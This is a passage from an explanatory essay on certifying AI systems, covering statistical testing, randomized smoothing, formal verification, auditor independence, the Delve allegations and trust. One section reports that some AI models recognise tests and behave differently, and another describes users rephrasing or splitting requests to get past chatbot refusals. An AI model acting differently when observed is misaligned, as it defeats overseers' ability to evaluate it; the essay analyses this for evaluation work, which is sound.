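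The saving is justified only if the starting belief is well founded. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that proved as safe as hoped. For a car, it might also rest on a simple backup system that can stop the car and contains no machine learning, because engineers know how to verify such systems. A company selling a new kind of AI model may have neither a record of similar systems nor such a backup.

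The method also cannot support any claim stronger than the original goal. If the assessor's only prior belief concerns a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, no number of perfect tests will justify a claim of 1 in 10,000. After accidents, the method is stricter than the classical calculation. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, showing that a fleet with 43 fatal failures is 20 per cent safer than human drivers would require about 79 billion miles, even with the 90 per cent starting belief, compared with about five billion under the classical calculation.

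Software updates also complicate reliability claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all tests behind such a claim to use the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues relax that rule according to how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no miles of its own. If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80 per cent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version itself but has only a comparison for the new one.

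Researchers are still working on this. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes counting part of the old evidence when a car that has driven safely in one place moves to another. Companies often count all of it or none. An assessor who moved the X-ray software to a new hospital might count 200 old cases as 100, but someone would still have to justify counting half. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company releases a system in stages. A small fleet first drives for a limited period, to limit what can go wrong, and each safe period justifies somewhat more driving.

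A starting belief can't always make up for weak evidence, and the simple calculation is still a good check on optimistic claims. A researcher who had worked on the RAND problem makes this point in another post from the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion. If the evidence wouldn't support a claim even if the car and its surroundings never changed, it won't support the claim in reality, where they do change.

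### Whether the cases are independent and representative

All these calculations assume that each case is drawn independently from the population in the claim, but the cases in a test set are often related. Suppose the 299 collapsed lungs in the X-ray test belong to only 60 patients, who had about five images each while they recovered. If the software tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the test effectively contains closer to 60 cases than 299, and rules out only miss rates above about 5 per cent.

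*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to tests that influence one another, where one failure makes the next failure more or less likely. Before testing, the assessor has to state how confident they are in each kind of dependence. In the X-ray test, it is easier to use only one image per patient.

Making the cases representative is harder. If 30 of the 299 are elderly patients, a perfect result rules out only miss rates above about 10 per cent for the elderly, and our hospital has unusually many elderly patients. The labels can also be wrong, because radiologists sometimes overlook a small collapsed lung and the hospital's archive then lists that image as normal. A tester who collects "all the collapsed lungs in the archive" gets only those that a human found, so the test omits the most difficult cases,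 where the hospital most wants help.

### Functional trustworthiness

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, and researchers in Linz have tried to build a certificate around these statistical requirements. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented their first catalogue of audit questions. It covered only low-risk systems that learn from labelled examples, so our X-ray software would have been too risky to qualify.

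Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, set out the principle behind the approach. They wrote it to criticise a draft of the EU's AI Act, which they thought demanded a great deal of documentation and no measurable quality. In their view, a certifier needs three things:

- a definition of the domain in which people will use the system, precise enough that someone could draw random cases from it
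- minimum performance requirements, derived from an analysis of the risks
- a test of the finished system on independent random cases from that domain

No formula can describe every chest X-ray a hospital might take. Nessler and colleagues therefore define the domain through a procedure for obtaining one case at a time. For our software, the procedure might read: "Pick a participating hospital at random, in proportion to how many adults it X-rays. Pick a day in the past year, then one adult X-rayed that day on a fixed machine." The definition would also specify the types of machine and how staff position the patient. It should be clear enough that an outside expert would collect the same kind of images.

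The performance requirement then follows from how much harm is acceptable. If the participating hospitals see 1,000 collapsed lungs a year and decide they can accept ten delayed diagnoses, the software may miss 1 in 100. This reverses the usual order, in which engineers build a system and then estimate how risky it is.

Nessler and colleagues are strictest about the test. They want the cases drawn after training has finished, and they want the developers to know nothing about them. Any breach of that separation, they write, "is cheating and invalidates the results". They therefore reject fixed test sets for certification. If the X-ray association used the same 200 images for every applicant, companies would gradually learn what was in them, even without trying to cheat. An engineer who hears that last year's version failed on images with a pacemaker will naturally add more such images to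 the training data, and the next score will then rise by more than the software has improved.

They also object to rules that require training data to be representative. A developer can train on perfectly balanced data and still end up with a biased system, or deliberately unbalance the data to correct a bias, so only a test of the finished system shows whether it is biased. That seems right, but a certifier who knows what is missing from the training data has a better idea of where to test.

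The approach gives a certificate a much clearer meaning than "appropriate accuracy" does, because the hospital could check whether the defined domain resembled its own patients. But the guarantee covers only the average over the whole domain. Suppose there are 50 equally busy hospitals, and the software misses 30 per cent of collapsed lungs at one of them, because of its old machines, and none anywhere else. The overall miss rate is 0.6 per cent, so the software meets the requirement and deserves its certificate, but the certificate is almost useless to our hospital if it is the one with the old machines.

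Nessler and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which is that many applications would need a large number of test cases. They also say that an updated system needs a new test, because any change can make some results better and others worse. A company that updates its software monthly would have to find 299 new cases of collapsed lung each time.

The group's more recent white paper, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), keeps the three requirements and reports what auditors found when they applied them. Common faults included test data that had leaked into training, vague definitions of the domain and no checks for changes in the data after release. The first two make a good test score meaningless, and auditors found them even at companies that had volunteered for an audit.

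### Users who search for failures

Random sampling works less well for chatbots. Nessler and colleagues think a certifier could sample typical opening questions and measure how often a chatbot answers them correctly. But conversations continue past the opening question, and if a chatbot refuses a request, a determined user will rephrase it, present it as fiction or split it into parts. That user is searching for rare failures, and a certifier can infer very little about how long the search will take from a failure rate measured on typical questions.

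This is also true of the nerve-agent example. A failure rate of one in ten million typical conversations might be tolerable if the failures occurred at random, mostly with people who had no use for the answer. But someone who wants the instructions may find a wording that works every time. Certifiers can hire experts to attack the system and report what they tried and for how long. The result depends on the experts' skill, and there is no population of attacks to sample at random.

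### Models that recognise a test

Another difficulty is that some AI models can tell when they are being tested, and some then behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. It warns that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

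A larger sample can't fix this problem, because the sample is unrepresentative. Ten thousand test conversations in which a model behaves well show how it behaves in conversations that look like tests. If it behaves differently with real users, the zero-failure bound for the tests doesn't apply to its conversations with them. The X-ray software is too simple for this to be a serious worry, but an assistant built on a large language model may not be.

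Auditors can reduce the problem by using realistic tests, such as conversations that resemble ordinary customers' requests, and by checking how the system behaves after release. They can also check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. None of these methods is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. An auditor who can't show that the model took the tests for real use should at least say so beside the result.

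### What "certified" means in mathematics

In machine learning research, a "certified" result is one with a mathematical proof, and the term does not imply approval by a certification body. The best-known proofs concern adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a system. For example, an attacker might change the pixels of an X-ray too slightly for a radiologist to see, and the software might then stop flagging a collapsed lung.

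Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter describe a method that works even for very large models in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the software on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. The researchers call the combination of software and voting a smoothed classifier.

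Suppose the software flags a noisy copy with probability *p*, where *p* is more than one half. An attacker who moves the image a distance *d* can lower that probability, but only so far. In the worst case it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. As long as the result stays above one half, most noisy copies still get a flag and the vote doesn't change. Since Φ(0) is one half, the answer is safe for any *d* smaller than:

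*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

The user has to estimate *p* from a sample and can use the zero-failure bound again. If the software flags all 299 noisy copies in a sample, the user can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is at least 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so with pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a σ of 0.25, the radius *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The user has established that, for this one image, no alteration smaller than 0.58 will change the smoothed classifier's answer. The claim covers every alteration below that size, including ones nobody has invented, and ordinary testing could never cover them all. The 5 per cent doubt comes only from the sampling, and the user can reduce it by making more copies. The original researchers worked with a doubt of 0.1 per cent per image.

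The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, so 0.58 is smaller than it sounds. An attacker could change one pixel by a little over half the range from black to white, but if the change were spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel could change by only about 0.26 per cent of the range. Making the whole image 1 per cent brighter would produce a distance of 2.24, nearly four times the radius, so the proof would not cover the change in brightness that the X-ray company forgot to retest, though that change may well be harmless.

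The proof also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the software misses a collapsed lung in all 299 noisy copies, the method will certify, with equal confidence, that small alterations won't change this wrong answer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the system's answer is both correct and provably stable. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent for alterations smaller than 0.5. More noise gives a larger radius, but it also hides the detail needed to detect small collapsed lungs.

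A vendor could call such software "certified robust" in a brochure even if no certification body had seen it. A purchasing officer who didn't know the term's mathematical meaning would probably assume that somebody had issued a certificate.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about much more than small changes to an image. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification, also mathematical, defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is correct. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Dalrymple later pursued the idea through the Safeguarded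 AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder.

Parts of the X-ray product would suit this approach well. A programmer could prove that the code never puts an image ahead of one with a higher score, whatever the scores are. Attempting this proof would have revealed, without any testing, that the programmer had sorted the queue the wrong way round. The world model is trivial here because the code deals only with a list of numbers.

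It is much harder to prove that the software catches 99 per cent of collapsed lungs. The specification would need a mathematical definition of a collapsed lung, and the world model would have to describe bodies, X-ray machines and the habits of the people who operate them. Nobody has such a model. A developer could learn one from data, but somebody would then have to measure its accuracy, probably by testing it on random cases.

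Supporters think the effort of proving safety is necessary because tests can't rule out rare disasters or deliberate deception. Tegmark and Omohundro go furthest in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). A proof covers all the cases in the model, however rare, and doesn't depend on whether the AI system detects that it is being observed. An outsider can also check the proof without trusting the company that produced it.

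Andrew Dickson sets out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof concerns symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Proving safety against the threats that worry people most, such as a new pathogen, would require a detailed model of human biology and accurate data about the starting conditions, and he doesn't expect either soon. Somebody would also have to keep inspecting a physical machine to make sure it still matched the description in the proof.

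Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model. They answer part of the objection in advance by allowing the model to be uncertain. It can set limits on what might happen without predicting the exact outcome. For example, an AI system that controls a power grid could be proved to keep the voltage within limits for any demand in a wide range. They also expect AI to help build models, write specifications and find proofs.

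That last expectation has held up well for proofs. AI systems now write long, computer-checkable proofs of difficult theorems, so the work of proving things is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2024. Faster proving doesn't resolve Dickson's main objection, which is about the model. The two sides agree most about narrow systems in well-understood settings, such as the power grid, and least about general-purpose assistants that talk to millions of people, for which someone would first have to define harm mathematically.

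Once a proof has made the stated risk tiny, nearly all of the remaining risk in Bloomfield and Rushby's formula comes from doubt about the world model. Reducing that doubt would require comparing the model with real events, but the disasters it is meant to predict are too rare to provide much data.

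## Independence: who pays the auditor and who checks the certifier

The auditors of the X-ray software had to make several decisions that could have gone either way, such as how seriously to take the missing retest. The company they were judging was paying for their time. ISO's own standard for bodies that certify management systems acknowledges that a certifier's income comes from its clients, and that this may threaten its impartiality. Critics of the arrangement argue as follows:

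1. The company under audit chooses the auditor and pays the fee.
2. It would rather pass than fail.
3. The people who rely on the certificate can't tell a careful audit from a careless one.
4. Lenient auditors therefore win business from strict ones.

Software that should fail can get a certificate without anyone taking a bribe. Suppose every certifier is honest but has a one in five chance of passing such software by mistake. If the maker can try up to three certifiers, and their mistakes are independent, its chance of getting a certificate is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

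### How well the premises hold

In most of the schemes described so far, the company being audited chooses or pays its auditor. Employers in New York hire their own bias auditors, and large online platforms pay for their audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. A company that needs a notified body under the AI Act can usually pick one. One exception is a biometric system meant for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, where the Act gives the notified body's job to a public authority.

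The second premise is mostly true. Some companies want to hear about their faults, because a fault costs them less if an auditor finds it before a patient sues. But a company can learn about its faults from a private audit. It pays extra for a certificate to show other people, and only a pass is useful for that. Some of the New York employers who paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it presumably did so because the results were worse than they had hoped.

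The third premise holds more strongly for some readers than for others. A large bank can demand the full audit report, question the auditor and run its own tests, while our hospital gets one page. But even the bank sees only its own supplier's report, so it couldn't tell if the auditor had written the same report for 200 other companies.

The usual reply to the fourth premise is that a certifier depends on its reputation, but the risk of losing it doesn't always deter misconduct. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron came to light, yet the risk of such a scandal hadn't stopped it in time. Enron had paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

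Reputation also deters bad audits only if somebody notices them and traces them to the auditor. Enron's bankruptcy drew attention to its audits. If a certifier wrongly passes our X-ray software, the result may be a few extra deaths spread over dozens of hospitals, and nobody may ever connect them with the audit. Concern for reputation may even make the certifier more lenient, because hospitals would like it to be known for rigour, but the software companies that pay it may prefer a certifier known for being quick and easy.

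### Changing the auditors' incentives in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors, who had to be recognised by the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test different rules, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

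They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid every auditor the same fee from a central pool, and set it high enough to cover a proper audit.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

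Under the old rules, the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but when the engineers took measurements, they found that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Many auditors, whom the regulator already recognised, measured smoke in both groups at the same time. They reported truthfully more often where the new rules applied, so bad equipment or a lack of training can't explain their behaviour under the old rules.

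The plants in the second group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers introduced central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. It also helped that pollution can be measured, because a second engineer can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. A second tester could similarly check the X-ray software by running it on fresh images. An auditor's judgement that a company "manages risks appropriately" would be much harder to check this way, because two honest auditors might disagree.

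### Privacy seals on bad websites

Evidence from the early web is less direct. TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display to reassure visitors. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse selection in online 'trust' certifications and search results*, compared sites carrying the seal with other popular sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for things like spam and unwanted software. By those ratings, 5.4 per cent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others, so the seal on its own was a slight reason to trust a site less.

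Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. The sites with the most to hide had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements weren't strict enough to keep them out. The seal itself didn't make the sites worse. SiteAdvisor also tested for some things that TRUSTe had never promised to check. About 95 per cent of the certified sites were fine.

In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly check of certified sites more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

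But the sites certified by a competitor, BBBOnline, were slightly more trustworthy than average, even though BBBOnline also charged its clients. Being paid by the auditee puts pressure on certifiers, but some evidently resist it and remain selective.

### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of helping hundreds of companies pass audits that hardly took place. Delve sells software that is supposed to get companies through security audits in days instead of months. Many of its customers wanted a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, ISO's standard for managing information security, or a SOC 2 report.

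In a SOC 2 report, a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls, following the rules of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Companies often advertise the report as a certificate, although strictly it isn't one. As with Malta's two types of audit, only a Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period.

The accusations rest largely on a spreadsheet that became public in December 2025 and contained links to customers' draft reports. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, writes as an employee of one of those customers and describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports from the leak. According to the post, 493 of them contained the same sentence about security software, and nearly all shared the same grammatical mistakes. All 259 Type II reports gave identical test results, including a sentence with a word missing.

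More seriously, DeepDelver alleges that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had filled in the description of its own company. Delve also allegedly gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, and used audit firms that signed whatever it sent them. According to the post, Delve cut its price for a SOC 2 report from $15,000 to $6,000 and included an ISO 27001 certificate after the customer mentioned a competitor.

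Delve denies all this. In its *Response to misleading claims*, it says that licensed auditors test the controls independently and that they alone issue the final reports, that customers can bring their own auditor, and that standard templates are normal in the industry. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, Delve's founders on 3 April called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Delve also accuses the writer of fabricating claims and taking screenshots out of context. One of the audit firms named in the post has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

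Templates could explain much of the repetition. Two start-ups that rent servers from the same cloud provider may well describe their security in the same words. Identical results are harder to explain this way. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor couldn't test how the company handled changes in key staff, because there had supposedly been none during the period. Even if each company had a 99 per cent chance of having no such change, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7 per cent. If each had a 95 per cent chance, it would be about 1 in 600,000.

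That calculation assumes the leaked files are genuine and the final reports matched the drafts. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the reports customers later published and found that only the signature had changed. Delve's main defence is that independent auditors issue the reports, but an auditor can sign a text that somebody else wrote. The most important question is whether the auditors tested anything before they signed. Their working papers should show that, but outsiders haven't seen them.

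The affair is also relevant to the third premise. If the analysis is right, hundreds of companies had been showing their customers nearly the same report, including the same mistakes. Each customer probably saw only one or two of these reports, so nothing looked odd until someone could compare them.

### Malware in LiteLLM

On 24 March, days after Delve's first denial, attackers published two infected versions of LiteLLM, a program that lets developers connect to more than 100 AI models through a single interface. The malware sent passwords and access keys to the attackers. The infected versions were available for about 40 minutes, TechInformed reports. LiteLLM's website advertised that the company was SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified, and the news site TechCrunch soon reported that Delve had handled the certification.

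The malware alone doesn't show that the certificates were false. A SOC 2 report covers particular controls during a past period, and one security expert quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that it was never meant to guarantee security. The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that it used when preparing new releases. Other companies use Trivy too, so an honestly audited company could have been infected the same way. A company with an invented report could also go for years without being attacked.

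LiteLLM's own account of what went wrong is more useful evidence. LiteLLM had stored permanent passwords for publishing releases where an infected scanner could reach them, and it hadn't fixed which version of Trivy to use, so it could pick up an infected one automatically. If, according to the SOC 2 report, an auditor had tested the controls on these things and found them working, there would be good reason to doubt the audit. If the report didn't cover them, it could be accurate and still not help anyone worried about this kind of attack.

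On 30 March, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* a new certification with Vanta, one of Delve's competitors, and a search for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later announced that the new report was ready. Replacing the old report doesn't show that anything was wrong with it, because with Delve in the news, a company with flawless certificates would have wanted new ones too.

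Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, says it was one of thousands of businesses affected by the malware. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes a class action in Texas, amended on 5 April, against Mercor, Delve and the company behind LiteLLM. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports, and they argue that LiteLLM implicitly admitted that its old certificates were inadequate when it decided to recertify. Mercor wasn't a Delve customer. When ComplianceHub.Wiki described the case, none of the allegations had been proven in court.

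According to The Tech, the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve, which it had backed, from its programme, and one of the founders described this as "parting ways". The AICPA has announced that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. It can discipline its own members and refer unlicensed auditors to the state authorities.

### Accreditation and peer review

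The most familiar remedy is accreditation, in which another body examines a certifier's procedures, reads some of its files and watches some of its audits. EU law allows each member state only one national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with the others. This makes it harder for a certifier to shop around for a lenient accreditor. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete for certifiers' business. In both systems, the certifier normally pays for its own accreditation, so the critics' argument can also be made about accreditors.

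Accreditation of AI certifiers is still new. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has described a project to develop accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

Accountants who write SOC 2 reports have peer review instead, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of their work. A reviewer who reads only one file may not notice that the auditor copied it from another. In the Journal of Accountancy article *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the AICPA warns that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as an implausibly short audit, may now compare about five files from different partners, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

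Peer review is a cheap way to catch copied reports, but the reviewers still depend on the goodwill of their own profession. The firm under review generally chooses and pays its reviewer. The accounting profession was embarrassed when Andersen collapsed shortly after Deloitte had reviewed its work and given it a clean report.

### Inspectors on the accounting model

After Enron, Congress took the largest part of the job of checking auditors away from the profession. In 2002 it set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. It can demand their working papers, fine them and bar them from auditing listed companies. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on those companies, and audit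 firms can't choose a different inspector.

In 2023, inspectors found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they examined. The figure fell to 39 per cent in 2024, and the Journal of Accountancy reports another significant decrease in 2025. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. An opinion may also be right even if the auditor didn't gather enough evidence for it.

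Auditors may learn what inspectors look for, so a fall in the number of deficiencies found doesn't prove that inspection improved audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) makes a better comparison, between foreign auditors whose governments let the PCAOB inspect them and those whose governments refused. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Clients don't welcome either message, so inspection seems to help even when clients choose and pay their auditors.

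An inspector of AI audits would have a harder job than the PCAOB, which can compare an audit with detailed standards for how much evidence is enough. AI auditors have few such standards. The inspector would also need staff who understand AI systems well enough to question the auditors' judgments, and such people are scarce. It could start with simpler checks, such as whether the auditor wrote the conclusion after collecting the evidence.

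### Paying the auditor some other way

Taking the choice of auditor away from the company addresses the problem more directly. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of environmental auditors in 2015. The scheme owner for the X-ray software could likewise charge every applicant a fixed fee, assign a certifier at random and use part of the money to repeat some of the tests on new images. If it repeated one audit in five, chosen at random, a certifier that falsified ten reports would have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them checked.

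The association that owns this scheme belongs to medical-software companies. It would collect money from its members and choose who judges them, which is better than letting each company choose but hardly independent. An association of hospitals might be stricter, but it would have to find the staff and the X-rays.

Random assignment can also pick an auditor without the right expertise. Someone who knows hiring software well may be unable to assess software that reads X-rays, so the draw has to be limited to certifiers with relevant experience. For the most advanced AI models, there may be only a few of these, and choosing at random among three organisations that all hope for the same company's next contract would do little to make them independent. They may also depend on the company for access to its models. An evaluator who can lose that access after an unwelcome report has a reason to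 soften its findings, whoever pays.

### Starting with individual auditors

The UK has decided to begin with the people who do the audits. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimates that more than 524 companies were selling AI assurance in the UK in 2024. The sector was worth about £1 billion to the economy that year, and the department thinks this could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035.

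According to the law firm Burges Salmon, DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of this work: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. The government gave priority to the first. Tech Monitor reports that the government thought certifying methods was too complex, slow and expensive for now, and that accrediting firms was not yet viable.

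DSIT committed to a framework of the skills AI assurance professionals need, a fund for new assurance methods, and a consortium that is meant to work towards an AI assurance profession and write a voluntary code of ethics. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the consortium had begun to take shape by June 2026, and BCS, the professional body for computing, was leading the work on professional standards.

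Certifying individual auditors first is understandable, because a country can't accredit competent firms until it has competent people to staff them. Certification might also give auditors a personal reason to resist pressure, since an employee told to pass a client could answer that they would lose their licence.

But none of the three models changes who pays, and qualifications alone did little in Gujarat. SOC 2 reports already require a licensed accountant, yet DeepDelver alleges that someone without that licence carried out some of the audits for Delve's customers. If so, the problem was that nobody enforced the rule. Certified AI auditors would need an inspector to check their work, which a voluntary code doesn't provide.

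### Scoring independence in the EU

The EU's AI Office has the narrower problem of deciding which outside evaluators to take seriously. Under the AI Act, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly those that could harm people on a large scale. The EU's code of practice for these companies gives outside evaluators a part in this. The Office discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its conclusions in October in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

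The Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An independent evaluator would be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. This goes further than ISO's definition of independence, which doesn't mention money. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence, and the Office says its views may change.

Independence is better measured by a score than by a yes or no. An evaluator that gets 2 per cent of its income from a developer is more independent than one that gets 60 per cent, although both are separate companies. But much would depend on how the Office combined the scores. If it simply added them up, a highly skilled team that depended on one developer for its income could outscore a competent team with no ties to that developer. A minimum score for independence would prevent that, but with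 so few experienced evaluators available, a strict minimum might rule out most of the people who know how to do the tests.

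## Trust: what a certificate gives people reason to believe

A hospital's purchasing officer can't sit in on the audit, and few hospitals would know how to judge an auditor's independence. The officer sees only a one-page certificate. How much it should change the officer's opinion of the software depends mostly on how often the certifier passes software that should fail, and the certificate doesn't include that rate.

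### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People can rely on something they don't trust, because reliance is an action. A radiologist who reads X-rays in the order the software sets is relying on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students said they had little trust in AI's answers because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They trusted human teaching assistants more but relied on them less. A radiologist alone on a night shift might likewise follow software they don't much trust.

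The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting people means depending on their goodwill, which involves more than expecting something to work. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his daily walk. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. On that view, a hospital can only rely on X-ray software, which has no goodwill towards it, but it can trust the company and the certifier, and they can betray that trust.

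Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her lectures *A Question of Trust* (2002) that increasing trust is a poor aim in itself. In her view, people should trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, and they need evidence they can assess to do so.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann's *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (1988) makes a different distinction, between trust and confidence. Someone who hires a babysitter knows it could go wrong and chooses to go ahead, which is trust. Someone who leaves home each morning without a weapon has confidence, because they haven't considered the alternatives. (Earlier, an auditor's confidence meant a degree of belief.) The purchasing officer has to trust, since they could buy other software or none. Most patients have confidence instead, because they don't know there was a choice.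 A successful certification scheme may eventually turn trust into confidence, as has happened with kettles, whose safety marks hardly anyone reads. That saves a lot of effort, but it also means few buyers would notice if the scheme got worse.

### When trust in AI is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines some of these ideas. In its account, people always trust an AI model to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it can do so and accept the risk that it can't, so someone who risks nothing may have an opinion about the model but doesn't trust it.

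Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. One could test this by making the model worse and seeing whether people trust it less. Suppose a radiologist trusts X-ray software because its screens look professional. If the software became less accurate, the screens would look the same and the radiologist would still trust it. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the software is excellent.

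The same test applies to certificates. If a hospital trusts software because it is certified, that trust is warranted only if the certifying body would have refused to certify worse software.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust in a model. People may understand how it reaches its answers and find the reasoning sensible, or they may see how it performs in an evaluation. The second kind of trust, they write, "is, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". An expert's opinion can supply it, and presumably so can a certificate. But the hospital must then decide whether to trust an expert who doesn't share its risk.

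Ideally, only systems able to meet a certification scheme's requirements would pass its evaluation. No certifier achieves this, so a certificate can only give people more reason to believe that a system meets those requirements.

### Trustworthy AI and acceptable risk

One stated aim of the EU's AI Act is to promote "trustworthy" AI. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), object that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk, so that a system counts as trustworthy if its risks are low enough by the Act's standards. They reviewed research on trust in public-sector AI and concluded that the EU had adopted too simple an idea of trust and was overselling what regulation could do. Even with regulation, people might trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserve.

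With the X-ray software, for example, hospitals might decide that ten delayed diagnoses a year are acceptable, and engineers might show that the software stays below ten. A patient could accept both facts and still refuse to trust a system that is allowed to fail people like them, within limits they had no part in setting.

A defender of the Act could reply that a law has to set some limit on risk, even if not every patient agrees with it. Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, keeping risk below that limit is a contract, and a system can be trustworthy with respect to that contract. This seems a good defence of the Act's requirements but a weaker defence of the word "trustworthy". A patient who hears only that word won't know that the contract allows for ten delayed diagnoses, and will probably assume a stricter limit.

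### What a certificate should do to belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. Suppose that 80 per cent of the companies that apply for the X-ray certificate have software that conforms to the scheme. The certifier passes 95 per cent of those, but also passes 30 per cent of the rest. Of 1,000 applicants, 800 conform and 760 of them pass. The other 200 don't conform, and 60 of them pass anyway. The certifier has issued 820 certificates, of which 760 are deserved, so the probability that certified software conforms is:

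(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30) ≈ 0.93

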